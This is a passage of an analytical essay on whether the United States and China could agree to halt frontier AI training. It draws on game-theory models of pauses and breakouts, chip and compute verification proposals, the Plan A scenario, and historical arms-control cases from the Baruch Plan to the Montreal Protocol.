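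The answer depends heavily on the risk estimate. In the formulas, s determines both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, so a government that expects less danger also expects less of a head start. Suppose instead that racing still raises an evenly matched country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but the risk of catastrophe is only 5%. The value of C needed for a mutual pause then rises from 1.6 to 6.8. With a 1% risk it is about 38, and with no risk, no value of C is high enough. Donald Trump's dismissals of an AI takeover suggest that he would put the risk very low.

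The model also uses the same value of C for both countries. If they were evenly matched but C were 5 for the United States and 1 for China, both would race, as in the earlier game in which only one country feared losing control. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave separate beliefs for later work.

There is also no way to convert the American lead of roughly six to eight months into a value of Δ, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size, so we cannot tell which row of the table describes the two countries today. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one country always builds it. The model therefore does not cover a government that thinks nobody will succeed for decades.

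They nevertheless think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because fear of AI has grown. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and the international network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in 2024. This evidence suggests growing concern among researchers and the public, but C measures how much worse than defeat Trump or Xi Jinping would consider a loss of control, which the evidence does not show.

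*The Selfish Moratorium*, a KU Leuven Chair Ethics and AI essay based on the paper, says that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. The essay claims only that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's interest, and the model supports that claim.

### What would change the game, and how much trust it would take

A prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when both countries come to value racing alone less than mutual restraint. In these models, several beliefs can bring that about:

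- Loss of control is reasonably likely in a rushed project, and would be much worse than defeat.
- Victory would bring a limited advantage, so a country could live with coming second.
- Cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning.
- The rival would discover cheating and respond before the cheat could win.
- Restraint has benefits of its own, such as a lower risk of war or a share in the gains from safer AI.

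A government does not need to hold all of these beliefs, since a strong view on one can make up for doubts about another. For example, a government that thinks loss of control is unlikely might still prefer restraint if it also thinks that winning would bring little advantage. Threats of sabotage or offers of trade could also make restraint more attractive by reducing what a government would gain from racing alone. But both governments have to prefer restraint. Asserting without argument that AI is a prisoner's dilemma assumes that at least one government rejects most of these beliefs, while asserting that it is a trust dilemma assumes that both accept enough of them.

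In a trust dilemma, each government still needs some confidence that the other will pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the more a government fears losing control, the less confidence it needs. For two evenly matched countries with the values used above, a government for which C is 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will pause. This threshold falls to 48% if C is 3 and to 20% if C is 5. Inspections that leave considerable doubt might therefore be enough for two governments that are very afraid of losing control, but governments that are only slightly worried would need much better proof.

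## Could each side check the other, and for how long?

Researchers think inspectors could already count the chips in known data centers, but would need a few more years of work on new equipment before they could check what those chips compute. Inspectors would also have to detect a violation early enough for the other country to respond. In an economic model from November 2026, the time to respond shrinks the longer a halt lasts, because both countries keep adding computing power.

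### What inspectors would look at

Inspectors would start with chips, because they are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could begin immediately if governments let them into data centers. They would count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure no declared chips left the building.

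They would also need to know whether a country had declared all its sites. Each government could look for large data centers and power supplies by satellite and use its intelligence services to test the other's declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 methods and warns that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. Even a perfect count at declared sites would give little assurance if a large undeclared site were easy to miss.

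Chip counts do not show what the chips are doing. The same data center can be used to answer customers' questions, which a moratorium would allow, or to train a new model, which it would forbid. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing power between these two uses among the things inspectors could verify at the time or soon after. Inspectors might also want proof that a company's researchers use only a model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives both as examples of claims that new technology could make provable.

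Neither government would let its rival read its companies' code, let alone its army's. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way around this:

1. Trusted hardware in a data center records a digital fingerprint of the code and data in use. The fingerprint does not reveal what they contain.
2. The developer later sends the code and data to a neutral data center that both countries have built and secured.
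3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint and test whether the computation followed the rules.
4. Inspectors learn the result but never see the code or data.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a stricter design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even encrypted. Engineers could add the system to existing hardware, but the design still needs criticism on paper before anyone tries to break a working version in a laboratory.

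### How close the technology is

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They based this on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly.

How soon each side could check the other depends heavily on the hardware used. New monitoring features inside AI chips would take several years to design and spread, and a rival could not easily confirm that they had no hidden purpose. Separate devices attached to a data center's network could be simpler and might be ready after several months of focused work. Some leading chips can already run computations on data that their operator cannot read, which would also help with verification.

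In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* listed tamper-proof hardware that protects privacy as a task for future research. By July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thought suitable monitoring technology was one to two years away (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten). He had recently recommended grants to groups building it, so he knows the field but is not a neutral judge. Harack and colleagues write that most AI computing will remain unverifiable without political will.

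*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical, noting that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable test for whether a system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for a conditional treaty, which depends on judging how dangerous a model is. It matters less for a training cap or a moratorium, because inspectors would measure chips and computation.

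Getting the two governments to accept inspections may be harder than getting the equipment for them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that AI and nuclear inspections would face similar problems, such as protecting secrets and counting items with both civilian and military uses. But he thought states would accept only less costly checks for AI, because they gave its dangers a lower priority. He expected them to accept costlier ones if the dangers became more pressing. The dangers did become more pressing in 2026, but none of that year's agreements between Washington and Beijing included inspections.

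### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes year by year how a verified agreement might work. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Axios, *First look*, 2026). They call the proposal Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

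In the plan that Astral Codex Ten describes, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then look for large data centers and follow sales records, which the planners estimate would find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries move these chips to licensed sites, where auditors from the other country can see what they are used for.

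Development continues until 2035 under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The planners stop at the level of top experts because they think guarded data centers could contain such systems but not a superintelligence. During the pause, these AIs would work on alignment.

The planners calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But they do not expect the arrangement to last forever, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller facilities train dangerous systems. A political quarrel could end the deal sooner.

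Kokotajlo has proposed a safeguard against that last danger. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would be able to destroy the computing power that the other had added since the deal began, so neither could use it to race if the deal collapsed. One method is a remote kill switch. The other is for the United States to build its new data centers in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

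Plan A describes what two willing governments might do, but it is not evidence that they would be willing. Alexander explains that the scenario assumes unusual foresight by the United States and normal behavior by other countries. The planners think China would agree partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but the Trump administration objects to that outcome. The 98.5% figure is the planners' own estimate, and in *Additional research for Plan A* they list verification among the most important subjects for further work.

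### How long one country could stop alone

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how long each country would have to respond if the other broke a pause. He begins with a leader that stops alone while a follower six months behind keeps going. In his main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

It takes longer than six months because the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn. In a simple version of the model, with constant research speed:

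catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Suppose diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at that point, so u is 4 and δ is about 13%. Halfway across the gap, diffusion has fallen by half and the follower moves at 60% of its original speed. By the end, only its own research remains, and it moves at 20% of that speed. The follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months but needs more than eight to close the rest.

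The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the six-month lag. From these two figures, Gan calculated that diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share for China. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in about six months.

Preventing copying could give the leader more time than slowing the growth of the follower's computing power. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time to about 15 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to just over 13. Gan does not estimate what either policy would cost.

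Some domestic safety rules could backfire if the follower kept racing. Gan tests a rule that makes the leader's researchers use older models, much like the waiting period Dario Amodei wants Congress to require. The rule lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe, but raises the worldwide chance of one from 80% to 87%. It slows the leader most when AI is close to its peak capability, which lets a less careful follower catch up. Gan did not test the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes.

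The 80% comes from assuming that unrestrained development by the leader alone would carry a 75% risk. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, reduces the worldwide risk to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length reduces it only slightly further, to 27%. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. Two years of mutual restraint reduce the risk to 7%, and three years to 2.3%. But these figures assume that the first country to reach AI better than top experts somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI too. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it also finishes, a two-year mutual pause still leaves a 79% risk.

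### When inspection is worth its price

For a mutual pause, Gan uses a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one succeeds in a breakout, meaning a secret resumption of restricted training. Development subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 90% of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5 to each country. A successful breakout is worth 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2 to the country that breaks out. Gan chose these values for illustration and says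 that no evidence guides those for survival and control.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then decide whether to comply. When inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own program and each gets a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because continuing to wait would give that country only 0.6.

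The agreement has to pass two tests, and the first is deterrence. If the chance of timely discovery is p, a country that cheats expects a payoff of 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), while a country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once p reaches about 32%.

Inspectors would therefore not need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But if a country tried a breakout anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. A government worried that its rival might make a mistake or gamble might find that unacceptable. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for in this example. Even if both spent as much as they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about 51% of the time.

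The second test is participation. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, inspectors would discover an ongoing breakout, and sets the price at 27 for each monthly discovery. The two tests become:

- **Deterrence:** discoveries per month must be at least 0.383/w.
- **Participation:** discoveries per month can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

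Here w is the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average, which both countries would pay for. At 6.89 months, the required rate equals the highest rate both would pay for. With a shorter window, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

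Passing both tests makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each country expects the other to cheat, both still race, as in a trust dilemma.

### Why the window shrinks

A pause in training does not stop companies from installing chips. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, while each country's research capacity grows more slowly, doubling every year. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up with the paused leader.

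| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of deterrence | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement no longer serves both countries' interests. By month 24, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring.

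A fixed inspection standard would become outdated in the same way. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect a breakout within a year, which is fast enough at the start. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors notice ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they noticed.

The date when cooperation stops being possible depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the price, cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. By then, Gan's three-year pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. At double the price, cooperation is never possible, because the countries would need a window of almost 14 months from the start. If the leader took two months to restart its program, the date would be earlier, at month 10.9.

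An agreement could also make restraint more valuable. Gan estimates that cooperation could last until month 25.5 if both countries did the same amount of safety research during the pause and inspectors verified it.

In the game, he counts a breakout as "decisive" as soon as the follower passes the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that waited out the full three years would still be first to reach AI better than top experts, at month 39.6, because it can do research much faster. The clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack or threaten its rival before losing it.

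Gan also assumes that the follower can restart its whole national program in secret. Under Plan A, nearly all of the follower's chips would be in audited facilities, so a secret project would have far fewer to use. This is partly why the planners estimate a decade while Gan estimates months, although the planners' estimate is also for a larger goal than catching a paused leader. If the two governments used their control of chip factories to stop the growth of computing power, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. That would make the agreement easier to keep but hurt chipmakers and every business that needed more computing power.

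Under Plan A, Kokotajlo wants frontier data centers to publish their training methods, which would make the agreement easier to enforce. But this could also weaken the agreement, because published methods would help a follower learn from the leader, and in Gan's model faster diffusion shortens the response window.

### Why similar rivals have less time

A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, while a follower with strong research of its own does not. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies how much it relies on diffusion:

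| Follower's progress from diffusion at the start | Response window at the start, in months | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| **81% (main example)** | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| **61%** | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| **41%** | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| **None** | 6.0 | Never |
| **None, with as much computing power as the leader** | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring the last of these followers takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with that follower could at least begin. By this reasoning, the American advantage in computing power makes an agreement easier to keep, so waiting until China has caught up would make keeping one harder.

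If the countries are equally capable, whichever one breaks out of the agreement takes the lead at once. If even the smallest lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, equal rivals can never sustain an agreement at his baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, they can cooperate until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

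This is a problem for Plan A, in which the two countries raise their ceiling together and would probably be close to equal by 2035. Equality would make the deal more attractive to China but remove the head start that gives the United States time to react. The planned five-year pause is also much longer than any of these estimates. However, Gan's estimate in months does not directly apply to it, because the pause he considers begins earlier, when AI can automate the engineering of new models but is not yet as capable as top experts.

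A follower that expects to do badly in a race is also harder to deter. In the main example, each country expects half of the strategic control if both race. If the follower expects only 45%, its share under the agreement is smaller too, so it has more to gain from a breakout. Cooperation then ends at month 10.8. China could be in this position if it thought a pause would preserve American dominance.

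In the main example, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If growing computing power shortened this time too, and 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

### How the level of danger changes the result

The risks in Gan's game are milder than those in his simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. When he puts the simulation's risks into the game, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout by the follower, because racing would probably be fatal. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader could credibly threaten to join one. Under these risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

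Lower risk causes the opposite problem. If a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart it is believable from the beginning, but avoiding it is worth less. Cooperation ends at month 0.1 at the baseline price of monitoring, and at month 5.3 at half that price. A government that put the danger well below 28%, as Donald Trump's public statements suggest he does, would pay for inspections only if they were much cheaper or restraint brought some other benefit.

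## What do past agreements between rivals show about motives?

Rival governments have often signed the same agreement for different reasons. In 1963, the United States worried most about a Chinese nuclear weapon and the Soviet Union about a West German one, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty appealed to both. Such agreements lasted when each side had its own reason to comply and could check the other's compliance from a distance. But they left both sides free to keep improving their nuclear weapons, so they are weak precedents for a halt to frontier AI training.

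### The leader asks the others to stop

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its negotiator at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy from the uranium mine onward. He took the idea from an earlier American report. According to Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant, the report expressed doubt that inspection and policing would be enough, so it proposed that the authority own all the material that could be used to make a bomb. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

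Under the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its atomic bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked, while every other country would immediately have to stop trying to build them. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses papers from Stalin's files to show how little the public positions revealed about motives. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he nevertheless approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak without one. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. That December the UN commission backed Baruch's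 proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption. Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for Moscow, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

Each government feared the other's bomb, but this fear gave neither a reason to go first. An AI freeze that left the United States with the better models would put China in a similar but less severe position, since China already has capable models.

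### One test ban, two fears

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive fallout from one American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public opposition to testing grew around the world.

When President Eisenhower considered a ban on nuclear tests, he was concerned about his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954. A panel of scientists later gave him a competitive reason to stop testing by advising that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon. State Department analysts guessed that Moscow saw a ban as an easy way to keep other countries from building bombs and to resist Chinese requests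 for them.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 began without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. That summer, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain also stopped. All three countries hurried to complete tests that autumn. The moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. American and Soviet military leaders pressed for more tests. Khrushchev resumed testing first, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

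Negotiators failed to turn the moratorium into a permanent ban largely because they could not agree on inspections. American analysts thought many more Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions than the experts had believed. The analysts were wrong, but their work was so secret that the error took years to find. By 1963 Washington considered 8 to 10 inspections a year sufficient and Kennedy was willing to discuss 5, but Moscow had suggested only 2 or 3. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

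The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground. Burr and Montford show that the American and Soviet governments both feared the spread of nuclear weapons but disagreed about which countries were the danger. The American secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that both sides would be better off if none of those countries had the bomb.

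China saw the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty as directed against it and refused to sign, then tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. The treaty greatly reduced fallout and remains in force, but the State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that it "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons."

### Why arms control is rare

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors is an example of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an inspection strong enough to show that a country is complying may also show its rival how to defeat it. Their model has one state that might secretly arm and a rival that might inspect it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter secret arming only if:

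[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

- **λ** is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period.
- **τ** is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war. The rival can offer up to this much as a reward for compliance.
- **G** is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if it were caught.
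- **k** is the cost of the attempt.

For illustration, let S be 2, G be 10 and k be 0.1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the rival needs at least a 39% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15%, that minimum rises to 65%.

The deal must also be safe for the country under inspection. Suppose inspections able to detect more than 50% of secret efforts would reveal so many of that country's weaknesses that its rival would rather attack or build up arms than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible in the slower case but not in the faster one.

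In Gan's model of an AI pause, the two countries also accept only limited inspection, but because of its cost. Coe and Vaynman think this cost is usually trivial compared with the cost of arming. In their model, rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. One explanation is that battleship limits were easier to monitor. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and Britain refused inspections that would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. The naval limits also favored the countries that were ahead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that the United States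 and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in their favor on Japan, which abandoned the treaties in the 1930s.

A rival can misread why a state resists inspections, as the United States did with Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that handled his personal security. He had reason to, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

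Better inspection methods can sometimes let rivals verify an agreement without exposing their secrets. In the early 1980s Washington demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Soviet Union also made banned and permitted missiles at the same factory, so American engineers designed a sensor for the factory exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of the permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals were using secrecy mostly to hide incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

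### Two agreements from 1972

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defenses and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country defenses in only two areas, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. A country with a nationwide shield could have been tempted to strike first and rely on the shield to stop a weakened retaliation.

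Maurer distinguishes three aims of arms control: to reduce armaments and the influence of those who promote them, to make a first strike less attractive, and to gain an advantage over a rival. He argues that the ABM Treaty's supporters advanced all three. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Washington and Beijing could have a similar interest in keeping other countries from catching up in AI.

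Neither agreement required inspectors. Satellites could count missile silos, and both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the satellites were meant to monitor (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). Coe and Vaynman argue that similar talks in 1964 failed because satellite surveillance was not yet good enough. The interim agreement still allowed each country to replace old missiles with better ones.

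The Soviet Union later broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites had found it by 1983, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. The treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build wider missile defenses, a change in motive that satellite monitoring could not prevent.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, had no formal means of checking compliance. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, in part because his advisers saw little military need for them alongside nuclear weapons. Washington therefore gave up little by signing, and the treaty held others to the same rule. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its program through a network of nominally civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk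 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the program until 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. Both governments had promised to give up biological weapons, but neither had a good way to prove it had done so. Even after the Soviet program was exposed, the United States resisted routine inspections, mainly to protect its own biodefense secrets.

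The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that hostile governments do not limit capabilities they consider critical, and that the United States tends to keep honoring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The biological weapons case strongly supports this view. The naval treaties and the Krasnoyarsk radar support it less, because other governments could see the ships and the radar.

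A ban on AI research would be closer to the biological weapons treaty than to the missile agreements, because small teams could do much of the banned work in ordinary offices, and it would look like permitted research.

### What an inspector could learn in a data center

Large data centers, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so a limit on their number or size might need few inspectors, at least until smaller sites could do the same work.

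The computation inside data centers resembles interwar aircraft production, because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the building or to monitoring hardware inside it. They might then learn a company's training methods, its customers' data, or which power and cooling equipment a saboteur should attack. They might even be able to steal a model's weights. Unlike a stolen missile design, which the thief would still have to build, stolen weights can be used by anyone with enough chips to run them.

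Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that inspections are more dangerous where governments hide more or where secret military work happens in the same building, and less dangerous at sites owned by civilian companies in countries where much information is already public. China is the more closed society, so its leaders could resist inspections even if they had stopped training. American companies with defense contracts would object too. The Iraqi case suggests that a refusal by either government would not prove it was cheating.

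Third-party inspectors could help if both governments trusted them not to leak. Like the missile sensor, the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose would disclose very little. It would show whether a computation was allowed and not much else.

Another option is a broader rule. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would not have had to tell a truck from an army transport, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A moratorium on all training above a set level is likewise easier to check than a ban on military AI because it also prohibits civilian training.

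### Weapon locks and the ozone layer

Governments can also cooperate without limiting weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Washington benefited because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. Moscow promised nothing in return, so Washington had no compliance to check.

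The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. AI safety methods can be harder to share because some, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, make models more useful as well as better behaved.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. The danger was common to all countries, but their interests still differed. American officials estimated that the health benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs. The chemical company DuPont, which came to support limits, could hope to sell substitutes. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the change.

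Governments report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can also measure the banned gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one of these gases, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Beijing cracked down, and emissions fell. The protocol is still in force, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

Bucknall and colleagues list several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. The table matches each to a historical case:

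| Reason to cooperate | Example they give | Closest case here | Need both sides share a fear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No country can manage the risk alone** | The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Montreal Protocol | Usually, though payments can persuade a less worried country |
| **The leader benefits from sharing a technology** | Weapon locks | Weapon locks | No, if the recipient finds the technology useful |
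| **Predictability reduces the risk of accidental war** | Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights | The 1972 missile agreements | Both must want to avoid war |
| **Sharing expertise and costs** | International Space Station | The 1958 meeting of test-detection experts, loosely | No |

The list is not meant to be complete, and it leaves out two motives that mattered in these cases, the wish to look peaceful and the wish to hold a rival back. Both helped produce the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing. Neither gives a government much reason to comply once it can cheat undetected or no longer cares how it looks.

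The cases suggest that two governments can keep an agreement without fearing the same thing, as long as each has its own reason to comply. A government worried about losing control of AI could in principle make a deal with one worried only about its rival. But the cases do not show that two such governments would give up a technology that one of them considered decisive.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

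In Coe and Vaynman's model, a weapon is valuable only for the power it brings over a rival, so both sides can save money by not building it. Frontier AI also earns money and may help with medicine or science. Halting training would sacrifice those benefits, and that loss could offset most or all of the savings. The chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol were profitable too, but manufacturers could develop substitutes for them, whereas more capable AI has no obvious substitute.

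Governments ran the nuclear test sites and could order testing to stop, but private companies build frontier AI, and their investors would resist a halt. DuPont's change of position on CFC limits suggests that companies will accept restrictions more readily if they can profit from a replacement for the restricted product. An AI company might profit from selling safer or more specialized systems.

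AI capability is also hard to measure. The ABM Treaty could cap the number of interceptors, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that other countries can detect. A training run leaves no such trace abroad, and its size in FLOP becomes a less reliable measure of the resulting model's capability as algorithms improve.

Finally, no AI disaster compares with Hiroshima. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed officials but did not kill large numbers of people. A catastrophe might make both governments more willing to negotiate, but the Baruch Plan failed little more than a year after Hiroshima, even though all the negotiators knew what the weapon could do.

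## Could deterrence or trade produce restraint?

A government that does not expect AI to escape human control might still limit its AI training if its rival threatened to wreck its AI projects, if it feared losing a close race, or if the rival paid it. Researchers have proposed agreements or standoffs based on each of these motives. None of the proposals would by itself halt frontier training in both countries, though threats and payments could help enforce a limit that inspectors could check.

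### Threatening to sabotage the rival

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had told Donald Trump weeks earlier that America must win the AI war. They argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence alone before it succeeded, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

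A government that trusts engineers to keep AI obedient has even more reason to fear a rival's superintelligence, because it would expect that system to obey the rival. The argument therefore does not depend on both governments fearing that they will lose control of AI.

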